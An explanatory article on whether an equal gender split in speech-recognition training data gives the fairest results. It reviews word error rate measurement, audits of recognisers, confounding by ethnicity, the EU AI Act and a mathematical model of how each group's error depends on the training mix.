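# Does a 50-50 gender split in training data give the fairest speech recognition?

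## How speech recognisers are trained and how a gender gap is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts recorded speech into text. Dictation programs, automatic captions and voice assistants all use such a system, called a recogniser. Recognisers often make more errors with one gender than the other, though not always the same one. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists four studies in which women fared worse, four in which men did, and three in which the result depended on the subgroup.

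The usual remedy for a gender gap is to train on equal amounts of speech from women and men. Some experiments have produced smaller gaps or fewer errors with other mixes. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit recommendation, which is that women should supply 60 to 70 per cent of the training recordings. Nearly all of this research compares only women and men, because most speech collections have no other gender labels.

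### Training

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Software first converts the sound into a series of measurements, one set for every 10 milliseconds, of how much energy the signal has at each frequency. A neural network, which is in essence a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), takes these measurements as input and produces text piece by piece, each piece being a letter or a fragment of a word. At every step it gives each possible next piece a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the quantity to minimise as

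$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

where $X$ is the recording and $y_i$ is the $i$-th of the $m$ pieces in the correct transcript. A correct piece to which the network gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum; one to which it gave only 0.1 adds about 2.3. After each small batch of recordings, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

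Each piece of transcript adds one term to this sum, so if women supply 30 per cent of the text, they supply 30 per cent of the terms. Splitting the text equally gives both genders the same number of terms, but it does not guarantee equal errors, because one group's speech may be harder to learn, or its training recordings may be less like the test speech.

Speech recognisers are often trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses far more data and in many systems needs no transcripts. Two widely used speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn regularities of speech by predicting what belongs in blanked-out stretches of a recording. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller transcribed set, and the model learns to output words only at this stage. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) puts the largest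 untranscribed sets at 1,000,000 hours and a typical academic set with transcripts at about 1,000.

Radford and colleagues pre-trained Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, on 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts. They intended it to work without fine-tuning, but ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned the "small" version, which has 244 million weights.

### Word error rate and the gender gap

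The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, a scoring program lines up the output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

Suppose a woman and a man each say the ten-word sentence "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon". For the woman, the recogniser outputs "the train to Leeds leaves from platform five at noon". That is one substitution, so her word error rate (WER) is 10 per cent. For the man, it outputs "the train to leads leaves platform nine at around noon", with one substitution ("leads"), one deletion ("from") and one insertion ("around"), so his WER is 30 per cent.

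The gender gap is men's WER minus women's, in percentage points. Here it is 30 − 10 = +20 points. The recogniser does better with women when the gap is positive and with men when it is negative.

WER can exceed 100 per cent because insertions have no upper limit. A recogniser that turns the single word "yes" into "yes I will" has a WER of 200 per cent. WER also gives every word the same weight, so the woman's wrong platform number counts the same as the man's missing "from", although only her error would make someone miss the train. Formatting differences count as errors too, such as "9" in place of "nine", unless the scorer first converts both texts to one style. On several test sets, Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to half after such a conversion. This makes comparisons of WER between papers unreliable.

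With many speakers in each group, researchers can either pool all of a group's words or average by speaker first. Herron and colleagues prefer averaging by speaker because it stops the most talkative people from dominating the result.

Papers also differ in how they express the gap, and the choice can change which recogniser has the wider one. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a Meta test set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States. The speakers answered broad prompts in their own words and reported their own gender, age, ethnicity and first language. On these recordings, a large version of Whisper had a WER of 3.86 per cent for women and 7.91 per cent for men, a gap of +4.05 points. A recogniser that Meta had trained on transcribed videos had WERs of 6.76 and 12.06 per cent,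 a gap of +5.30 points. Whisper's gap is narrower in points, but Veliche and colleagues divide the difference by the WER of the group with the higher WER, which makes Whisper's gap wider, at 51 per cent against 44.

Neither number isolates the effect of gender, because a gap measured on a test set depends partly on which speakers are in it. In Fair-Speech, many more of the recordings of Black speakers come from men than from women, and recognisers tend to make more errors with Black speakers than with others. When Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech and compared only men and women who matched on every other label, the gender difference was no longer statistically significant.

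### What "50-50" can mean

The gender mix of a training set is the share of it that comes from women, which depends on what is counted. LibriSpeech, a collection used in several of the experiments on gender mix, contains about 1,000 hours of English from volunteer-read audiobooks, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*. LibriSpeech's makers ran an older recogniser on recordings of all the speakers, then put the speakers with lower error rates into a "clean" portion and the rest into a harder portion called "other".

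In LibriSpeech's training set, 1,128 women read for 465 hours and 1,210 men for 496 hours, so women are 48.2 per cent of the speakers and supply 48.4 per cent of the time. The two shares are close because the designers also balanced reading time per person, which averages 24.8 minutes for women and 24.6 for men. The set consists of 5,466 recordings of about ten and a half minutes each, and women read 2,671 of them, or 48.9 per cent. ElGhazaly and colleagues call these recordings chapters, while Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) report the same totals in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* but call them books. Researchers can also count utterances, the roughly sentence-length pieces into which they cut recordings for training. Equal numbers of utterances mean equal hours only if women's and men's utterances are equally long on average.

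In other datasets, the gender split depends on whether one counts speakers, recordings or hours. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022) describes a balanced training set of French TED talks with 34 hours and 9 minutes from each gender, but 388 women and 550 men recorded those hours. *SPIRE-SIES* (2023), which presents a collection of Indian English, also calls its data gender balanced, though women's share of the speakers is closer to half than their share of the recordings. The difference is widest in the French radio and television material of *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019), where women are a third of the speakers but have less than a quarter of the speaking time.

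| Women's share of | Speakers | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech training set | 48.2% | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| French TED talks, balanced set | 41.4% | – | 50.0% |
| SPIRE-SIES | 48.6% | 45.4% | – |
| French broadcasts, training set | 33.2% | – | 22.6% |

A training set with equal numbers of women and men, drawn at random from the French broadcasts, would be 50-50 by speakers, but women would supply only about 37 per cent of the hours. It is not obvious whether speakers or hours should matter more. Hours determine how much of each gender's speech the network trains on, while the number of speakers limits how many different voices that speech contains.

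The percentage of women's speech in a training set also doesn't specify how much speech the set contains. An experimenter can raise that percentage by adding women's recordings, which enlarges the set, or by replacing men's recordings with women's, which keeps the size constant but leaves less male speech to learn from. If men's WER rises after a replacement, the loss of men's recordings may fully explain the rise.

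The gender mix can also differ between stages of training. Garnerin and colleagues trained their recognisers from scratch on transcribed speech, so each recogniser had a single mix. In the French TED experiment, researchers pre-trained one model on 1,041 hours of women's speech and another on 1,006 hours of men's, and took three existing models with mixed pre-training data for comparison. They then built recognisers from all five using the same balanced set of transcribed talks. The recogniser built from the men's model therefore had a 50-50 split in its second stage of training, even though its pre-training data was entirely male.

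Experimenters who fine-tune Whisper control only the gender mix of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI has released the models but not the original training data, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the 680,000 hours came from women. That is about 700 times as much audio as the LibriSpeech training set. For a fine-tuned Whisper, "50 per cent women" therefore describes only a small final part of its training data.

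### Three things "fairest" can mean

Even with the mix and the measure settled, "fairest" can mean at least three things. One is the smallest gender gap, whichever gender it favours. Another is the lowest worst-group error, which is the WER for whichever gender the system recognises worse. A third is the lowest average error over both genders, which is strictly an aim about accuracy, although recommendations about fairness often include it.

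Two invented recognisers show how far the aims can diverge:

| | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gender gap | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 5% | 8% | +3 points | 8% | 6.5% |
| Recogniser B | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 12% | 12% |

Women and men would both, on average, do better with A, even though B is perfectly fair when judged by the gap alone. A company that replaced A with B would close the gap purely by making its product worse. Measuring the worst-group error reveals this problem, because that error can fall only if the system improves for the group it serves worst.

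Worst-group error and average error can also rank recognisers differently. Suppose a third recogniser has a WER of 3 per cent for women and 9 per cent for men. Its average of 6 per cent is slightly lower than A's, but its worst-group error is 9 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for A. If women and men use the system equally, the third recogniser is the better choice for minimising total mistakes, but A is better for limiting errors in the worse-off group.

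Real systems show the same pattern as A and B. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech and divided the WER of the worst-recognised ethnic group by that of the best-recognised. The most equal system, a wav2vec 2.0 model, had a ratio of 1.58 but a WER of 41.6 per cent for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer recogniser built around a language model, had a ratio of 3.03 but a WER of only 8.45 per cent for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call the wav2vec 2.0 result "low-accuracy parity" and advise researchers to publish each group's WER next to any measure of disparity.

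The recommendation of 60 to 70 per cent women mixes two of these aims, because ElGhazaly and colleagues chose 60 per cent for its small gap and 70 per cent for its low overall error.

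## Why a balanced mix was expected to be fairest

A recogniser usually makes fewer errors on speech that resembles its training data, so a group that supplies little of that data is likely to get worse results. If women supply too little, the obvious remedy is to raise their share to match men's.

Let $p$ be women's share of a training set of fixed size, and let $W(p)$ and $M(p)$ be the resulting WERs for women and men. The assumption is that the gender gap, $|M(p) - W(p)|$, is smallest at $p = 1/2$.

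The expectation that a balanced mix is fairest rests on two premises. The first is that a group's WER falls as its share of the training data rises. The second is symmetry, meaning that women's and men's speech are equally hard to recognise, so women's WER at any given share equals men's WER at the same share. If $W(p)$ and $M(p)$ are women's and men's WER when women's share of the data is $p$, then $W(p) = M(1-p)$, and the two WERs are equal at $p = 1/2$. Evidence that an under-represented group gets worse results supports only the first premise, so symmetry needs separate evidence.

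Speech researchers took the idea that balanced training data would be fairest partly from research on face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, found error rates up to 34 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men. Many researchers blamed the small number of women and dark-skinned people in the training photographs. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition: Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*, Liu, Picheny and colleagues (2021) reasoned that speech recognition might well have similar problems, and noted that researchers often attribute its unfairness to a shortage of training data from some groups.

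### The French broadcast study

In 2019, *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* provided evidence from speech recognition. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French radio and television, all of it prepared speech such as news. Women made up a third of the 2,506 speakers and had 23 per cent of the speaking time.

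The test set contained 70 hours from twelve programmes, including about 14 hours of unscripted talk such as debates and entertainment. The researchers calculated a word error rate for each speaker in each episode and averaged the results. The average for women was 42.9 per cent, 8.6 points higher than the 34.3 per cent for men. The researchers concluded that unbalanced training data had biased the recogniser.

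The researchers also sorted speakers by role. "Anchors" had more than 1 per cent of both the speaking turns and the speaking time in a programme, while "punctual" speakers, mostly guests and members of the public, had less than 1 per cent of each. Anchors made up under 4 per cent of the training speakers but accounted for 36 per cent of the speaking time. Women were 29 per cent of the anchors and spoke for an average of 15.9 minutes each, compared with 25.2 minutes for male anchors.

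The median WERs show how much the gap depended on role and type of speech:

| Test speech | Women's median WER | Men's median WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% | −4 points |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% | 0 points |
| Punctual speakers | 39% | 29% | −10 points |
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% | +3 points |
| Unscripted speech | 61% | 37% | −24 points |

Every row comes from the same recogniser and training data, so women's low share of that data cannot by itself explain the differences between rows. At the strict threshold the researchers used, the gender difference was not significant among anchors, where men and women tied, or in prepared speech, where women had a small advantage.

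Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier suggested one way the imbalance in the training data might still matter. Their software adjusted itself to each speaker as it transcribed. Anchors talk enough for this adjustment to work well, but the transcription of a guest who says a few sentences depends mostly on the original model, which had learned mainly from men. The researchers proposed testing this by switching the adjustment off, but did not do so in the study. Other explanations are possible, since women and men on unscripted programmes may have differed in topic, background noise or how often others interrupted them.

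The study also did not vary the gender mix of the training data. It compared women with men on one recogniser. A recogniser trained on more women's speech might have had a smaller gap, no gap or a gap in the other direction.

### Audits with different results

An audit tests a finished recogniser on different groups of speakers. Some early audits matched the French result. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (Ngueajio and Washington, 2022) describes a test of YouTube's automatic captions on 80 speakers from five English dialect regions, in which women had significantly higher WER. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng, Kudina and colleagues, 2021) reports that a follow-up with 39 speakers found no gender difference.

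Other audits found the reverse. *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005) examined 20 hours of broadcast and telephone speech in French and American English. Women's WER was lower in every condition, by 0.7 to 7 per cent. The researchers looked for reasons in how people spoke, and found that women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations and men used more repetitions and filled pauses such as "um". If such habits make men's speech harder to recognise, men might need more than half of the training data to reach the same WER as women.

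Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dutch. They trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech from 1,185 women and 1,678 men, so women were 41 per cent of the speakers. On news broadcasts, the word error rate (WER) was almost the same for women (5.5 per cent) and men (5.4 per cent). On telephone conversations, it was 17.9 per cent for women and 23.2 per cent for men, a gap of 5.3 points in favour of the under-represented gender. The team also tested children, teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers, both reading aloud and talking to a machine. Women and girls had the lower WER in eight of those ten comparisons.

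A nearly balanced training set can leave a gap as well. Liu and colleagues tested four recognisers on Casual Conversations, videos in which 3,011 paid participants in the United States talk about everyday subjects. One was trained on LibriSpeech, where women supply 48 per cent of the hours. Its WER was 31.8 per cent for women and 37.1 for men, a gap of 5.3 points. The other three, which Facebook had trained on social media videos, also had lower WERs for women, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Fine-tuning two of those three on more speech from Casual Conversations reduced errors for both genders, but men's WER stayed more than 40 per cent above women's.

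The direction can change with the kind of speech even within one model. Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, tested five sizes of Whisper on Dutch. On sentences that volunteers read aloud, the two largest versions had gaps of +0.9 and +0.7 points, which were statistically significant, while the smallest had a non-significant gap of −1.6. On Dutch public broadcasts, the most accurate version had these results:

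| Type of programme | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and news | 15.7% | 19.9% | +4.2 points |
| Radio | 20.6% | 33.1% | +12.5 points |
| Comedy, children's and informal talk shows | 36.0% | 31.2% | −4.8 points |

Among the Dutch programmes, recognition was worse for women only in the informal ones, and that difference was not statistically significant. Recognition was also worse for women in the unscripted French speech.

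The widest of these audits, *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024), covers 19 languages. It tested Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta, on two collections of read speech and one of speeches from the European Parliament. On average, both models did better with women on two of the three collections. Which gender they did better with changed with the language and the collection, and sometimes differed between the two models on the same recordings.

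Attanasio and colleagues looked for a cause in the test recordings. Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and types of word often differed between women and men, but none of them consistently accounted for the gaps. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to infer a speaker's gender from Whisper's internal calculations. Whisper's results tended to be more favourable to women in languages where the classifier did better, and the correlation across the 19 languages had a magnitude of 0.65. This suggests that the gap depends on something Whisper learned in training, but it doesn't show what that was.

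The same audit included a few people who chose "other" as their gender. Whisper's error rate for them was 37 per cent higher than for men in German, but the two rates were the same in English. These figures are exploratory because there were only 8 to 86 recordings per language. A 50-50 split between women and men does not cover these speakers.

Tests of recent recognisers have not settled the matter. All nine that Ginjala and colleagues tested in 2026 did better with women on Fair-Speech, where men's WER was 1.3 to 2.4 times women's. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, the same nine did equally well with both genders or slightly better with men. The mix of people in Fair-Speech is a better explanation than Ginjala and colleagues' suggestion that it exposes differences between voices because everyone in it reads the same sentences. That cannot be the reason, because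 the speakers answered prompts in their own words.

### Gender and ethnicity in Fair-Speech

Black speakers account for 29 per cent of the recordings in Fair-Speech, and most of those recordings come from men. The large version of Whisper that Veliche and colleagues tested had a word error rate of 9.52 per cent for Black speakers and about 4 per cent for everyone else. This difference raises men's average error rate even if Whisper is equally accurate for women and men of the same ethnicity.

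Suppose that WER is 10 per cent for Black speakers and 4 per cent for all others, whatever their gender, and that Black speakers supply 45 per cent of men's recordings but 16 per cent of women's. Then

$$\text{men's WER} = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 4 = 6.7$$

$$\text{women's WER} = 0.16 \times 10 + 0.84 \times 4 \approx 5.0$$

The result is a gap of +1.7 points even though gender has no effect. Ethnicity is a confounder here, a third factor linked to both gender and errors that makes gender look more important than it is.

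Veliche and colleagues tested whether the gender difference in one of Meta's recognisers could be due to chance. After allowing for differences between individual speakers, they estimated men's error rate at 1.39 times women's, with an uncertainty range of 1.26 to 1.53. But gender was the only group label in the calculation, so it did not account for the imbalance in ethnicity.

However, ethnicity probably does not explain the whole gap. If every recording of a Black speaker in Fair-Speech came from a man, and gender made no difference within ethnic groups, Whisper's gap would be about 3.6 points, but the actual gap is 4.05.

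The gender gap may be larger among Black speakers. Ngueajio and Washington describe a test of five commercial recognisers in which WER differed significantly between Black women and Black men but was similar for white women and white men. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), men had higher WER than women in every analysis and with every recogniser, though only some of the differences were significant.

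This could still be true even though the gender difference was no longer statistically significant when Herron and colleagues compared otherwise similar people. In some subgroups women did much worse than men, and in others they did much better. Small samples are also a problem. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 35 speakers in each. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 4-point difference would take about 220 in each, and Fair-Speech has only 180 Black speakers of both genders together. Their result shows that the raw Fair-Speech gap is a poor measure of the effect of gender, but it is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

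### Why audits cannot locate the best mix

Finding the fairest mix requires knowing how the gap changes with women's share of the training data. An audit measures the gap at only one share, which is often unknown. Attanasio and colleagues could not compare gaps with training shares because neither OpenAI nor Meta had released the gender distribution of its data. Liu and colleagues did not know the shares in Facebook's video data either, even though they worked for the company.

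Where the share is known, so much else differs that the results do not form a usable curve:

| Recogniser | Women's share of training data | Test speech | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French broadcast recogniser | 23% of hours | French radio and television | −8.6 points |
| Feng and colleagues' recogniser | 41% of speakers | Dutch news | −0.1 points |
| Feng and colleagues' recogniser | 41% of speakers | Dutch telephone calls | +5.3 points |
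| Liu and colleagues' LibriSpeech recogniser | 48% of hours | Casual Conversations | +5.3 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 48% of hours, in fine-tuning | Common Voice, English | −2.4 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 48% of hours, in fine-tuning | Fair-Speech | +10.4 points |
| Whisper small | Unpublished | Common Voice, English | −0.8 points |
| Whisper small | Unpublished | Fair-Speech | +6.8 points |

The French and Dutch results can't show what percentage of women in the training data would give a zero gap, because the recognisers differ in language, software and amount of training data, and their test speakers differ too. A straight line from the French result to the Dutch telephone result would put the zero gap at about 34 per cent women, and a line to the Dutch news result would put it at about 42 per cent.

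The two wav2vec 2.0 rows are for the same recogniser, but the gap changes sign between the test sets. An equal split therefore cannot guarantee equal errors on every test. It could still give a smaller gap than other mixes, since a gap of +10.4 points at 48 per cent women might be even larger at 30 or 70 per cent. Testing this requires training the same recogniser several times while changing only the gender mix, as researchers have since done with Whisper and several other models.

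### Balance as standard practice

The assumption was put into practice before such experiments could test it. LibriSpeech, SPIRE-SIES and the French TED set were all built with gender balance as a goal. Balance is an easy target to set while collecting recordings, before there is a recogniser whose errors can be measured. It has uses besides fairness, such as providing enough speech to study each gender.

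Researchers have recommended balance even when their own results gave it little support. Feng and colleagues found a lower WER for women in a system trained on fewer women than men, yet advised developers to aim for "a balanced representation of all types of speakers". Adding women's speech to reach an equal split could have widened the gender gap they measured. Their advice also covered age, accent and native language, where the evidence was stronger. For example, the recogniser was trained on speech recorded in the Netherlands and made far more errors with most speakers from Flanders.

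Google made a similar argument when the YouTube caption study drew press attention. It told The Daily Dot that a diverse training set was extremely important and that its recogniser learned from speakers of different genders, ages and accents. It added that it had found a 10 per cent lower WER for women in its own research. However, a diverse training set need not have equal shares of men and women, and Google's statement did not give the gender mix.

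In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warned against treating bias as only a dataset imbalance. One of their examples is telephone compression, which degrades women's speech more than men's. A training set of phone calls could contain equal hours from each gender and still carry less usable detail about women's speech.

### What the EU AI Act requires

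Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rules do not cover every dictation or captioning program, but they could cover speech recognition in a tool that screens job applicants. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

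Article 10 sets no gender shares, and a "representative" sample is ordinarily one that resembles the population it stands for. That implies a split of about 50-50 for a product that women and men use equally, and about 80 per cent women for a helpline where 80 per cent of callers are women. For a system that indexes French broadcasts like those in the 2019 study, it could imply 23 per cent women by speaking time, the same imbalance that Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier blamed for the gap. The duty to counter bias could then justify a larger share for women, but the Act leaves developers to work out how much larger.

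## What theory predicts about the fairest mix

Several research teams have developed mathematical theories of how each group's errors should change with the training mix in machine learning generally. They tested these theories on images, text and tables of personal data, but not on speech. The mathematics still shows what would have to be true of women's and men's speech for 50-50 to be the fairest mix.

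### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed that the error rate for a group $g$ is roughly the sum of three terms:

$$\text{error}_g = \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from everyone.

The term $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$ is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. The exponent $p$ sets how quickly it shrinks. If $p$ is 0.5, four times as much data from the group halves this term. The term $\tau_g^2 n^{-q}$ shrinks with data from any group. In speech recognition it might cover spelling and word order, which a recogniser can learn equally well from women and men. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error floor, the error that would remain however much data the group had.

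Rolf and colleagues derive a formula of this shape for a simple case in which two groups have the same linear equation except for its constant. Data from both groups helps to estimate the shared coefficients, but only a group's own data helps to estimate its constant.

Suppose the total amount of data is fixed and women supply a share $s$ of it ($p$ now stands for the exponent). Changing $s$ affects errors only through the own-group terms, because the all-data term and the floors don't depend on it. If women and men have the same values of $\sigma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$, the symmetry premise holds and the two errors are equal at 50-50. Otherwise, they are equal there only by coincidence, for instance if one gender's higher floor offsets its smaller own-group term.

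As women's share of the training data, $s$, rises, women's error falls and men's rises, so the two curves can cross only once. They cross above 50 per cent women if women have the higher error at 50-50, and below it if men do. Worst-group error is lowest at the crossing, because moving in either direction raises one gender's error above the level both shared there.

The formula can be used to check any claimed best mix. If errors are most equal at 60 per cent women, women should have had the higher word error rate (WER) at 50-50. In the audits, Liu and colleagues' LibriSpeech recogniser, trained on 48 per cent women, did better with women on Casual Conversations, so the formula puts the point of equal errors for that test set below 48 per cent. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, trained with the same share of women, did better with men on Common Voice, so the formula puts the point for that test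 set above 48 per cent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that WER follows the formula. Let $p$ be 0.5, and let the all-data term and the floor together add 5 points to both genders' WER. At 50-50, the own-group term is 2.4 points for women and 2.0 for men, so women's speech is slightly harder to learn. At any other share,

$$W(s) = 5 + 2.4\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{s}} \qquad M(s) = 5 + 2.0\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{1-s}}$$

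| Women's share | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gender gap | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.10% | 6.69% | −1.41 points | 7.39% |
| 50% | 7.40% | 7.00% | −0.40 points | 7.20% |
| 53% | 7.33% | 7.06% | −0.27 points | 7.20% |
| 59% | 7.21% | 7.21% | 0.00 points | 7.21% |
| 70% | 7.03% | 7.58% | +0.55 points | 7.31% |

To find the share with equal errors, set $W(s) = M(s)$. Everything cancels except the ratio of the own-group terms:

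$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{2.4}{2.0}\right)^{1/p} = 1.2^2 = 1.44$$

This gives 59 per cent women. Average error has its minimum elsewhere. It is lowest where moving one more hour of data from men to women would help women exactly as much as it would hurt men. Rolf and colleagues work out this point for any number of groups. For two groups of equal size in the population, it is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{2.4}{2.0}\right)^{1/(p+1)} = 1.2^{2/3} \approx 1.13$$

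or 53 per cent women. The exponent is smaller, so the mix with the lowest average error always lies closer to 50-50 than the mix with equal errors, as long as the floors are equal.

The choice between these mixes makes little difference in this example. Going from 50 to 59 per cent women closes a gap of only 0.4 points, and about half of that comes from making men's results worse. A difference that small is hard to tell from chance. In the Dutch tests of Whisper, even a gap of −1.6 points was not statistically significant. Choosing 53 per cent instead of 50 lowers the average error by 0.003 points, or about one word in 33,000.

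If women and men do not use the system equally, the mix that minimises average error shifts towards the larger group, but not as far as that group's share of users. On the helpline where 80 per cent of callers are women, if the two genders are equally hard to recognise and $p$ is 0.5, average error per caller is lowest when women supply 72 per cent of the data. Men then supply 28 per cent, although they make only 20 per cent of the calls. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when all groups have the same $\sigma$, a small group should supply more than its population share of the data to minimise average error. This is because an extra example reduces a group's error more when the group has little data.

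### When one gender has a higher error floor

If women's error floor is one point higher and everything else stays the same, more training data cannot remove the extra error, which might come from telephone compression.

| Women's share | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gender gap | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.40% | 7.00% | −1.40 points | 7.70% |
| 59% | 8.21% | 7.21% | −1.00 points | 7.71% |
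| 70% | 8.03% | 7.58% | −0.45 points | 7.81% |
| 77% | 7.94% | 7.94% | 0.00 points | 7.94% |

Equal error rates now require training data that is about 77 per cent women's speech. Compared with a 50-50 split, women's WER falls by 0.46 points and men's rises by 0.94, so the average rises by 0.24 points. Men lose more than women gain because men now supply less than a quarter of the data, and the less data a group has, the more each lost hour raises its error. The average error is still lowest at 53 per cent women, because the floor doesn't depend on the mix.

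Training data with 77 per cent women is fairer than an even split when judged by the gap or by worst-group error, but it produces more errors in total. A better way to help women without raising men's errors as much would be to find and address the cause of women's higher error floor, for example by using better microphones or phone lines.

With unequal floors, the fairest mix also depends on the size of the training set, even with the same recogniser and speakers. Four times as much data would halve both own-group terms, but women's floor would still be one point higher than men's. Equal errors would then require about 86 per cent women instead of 77.

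### How well the formula fits real data

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, including photographs, skin images and book reviews. They split one dataset, from the 1994 US census, by sex and used it to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset they kept the training set the same size and varied the mix from entirely one group to entirely the other, with ten trials at each mix.

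Average error was mostly flat across the middle range of mixes, while the errors of individual groups could change a lot, as in the worked example. The fitted curves followed each group's overall trend, but the best exponent often differed between groups. The formula for the lowest average error assumes that all groups share one exponent. In the census data, the best exponent was 0.21 for men but 0.018 for women. At those values, doubling men's data would cut the men's own-group term by about 14 per cent, while doubling women's data would cut the women's by about 1 per cent.

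The mix that gives equal errors depends heavily on the exponent, especially when the exponent is small. If $p$ in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the same 2.4 and 2.0 points at 50-50, equal errors would require 86 per cent women. If $p$ were 1, they would require 55 per cent. Calculating the fairest mix from this formula would therefore require an accurate value for the exponent.

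Rolf and colleagues tried something close to this with reviews of history and fantasy books. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of each kind, fitted the formula and calculated the mix that should give the lowest worst-group error in a larger training set. On average, the calculated mixes did better than equal shares. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The researchers advise treating such estimates as one signal among many.

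The formula also assumes that data from other groups never makes results worse, which did not hold for the skin images. These came from several studies, the largest of which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving that study out raised the score on the others from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. All of its images showed benign lesions, so including it may have made the model underestimate how common cancer was in the other studies.

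In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) later followed the same procedure on chest X-rays and had similar trouble fitting the formula. Small changes in the data changed the fits a great deal. For women's X-rays, the estimate of $\tau$ was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They attributed this to groups whose results barely improved with more of their own data, because the rate at which a curve falls is very hard to estimate when the curve is nearly flat. They switched to fitting straight lines, which can show whether the mix matters but cannot locate a best mix.

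### When the mix hardly matters

In the worked example with equal floors, average error stays within 0.05 points of its minimum at any mix from 41 to 64 per cent women. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similar plateau with a different mathematical model. They modelled a classifier that chooses between two answers for a population with two groups, which makes four combinations of group and answer. They calculated the accuracy for each of 117,649 ways of dividing the training data among the four. Equal quarters gave an average accuracy of 92.1 per cent, and the top tenth of the mixes, nearly 12,000, reached at least 91.8 per cent.

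A flat average error can hide changes in each group's error, but sometimes the groups' errors are flat too. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this happens when $\sigma$ is close to zero, meaning that other people's data reduces a group's error as much as the group's own data does. It also happens when the exponent is tiny, or when the training set is already so large that the own-group terms have almost vanished.

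An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar argument about medical data. If measurements relate to diagnoses in the same way in two groups, a shortage of data from one group need not lower accuracy for that group. Even if the relationship differs, a modern network is flexible enough to learn both relationships, although common training methods tend to favour the majority group.

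Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, which predicts that the more differently a pre-trained model represents two groups, the more their mix in the training data matters. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer uses those numbers to choose an answer. If women's and men's X-rays of the same condition have similar representations, the last layer can learn the condition equally well from either.

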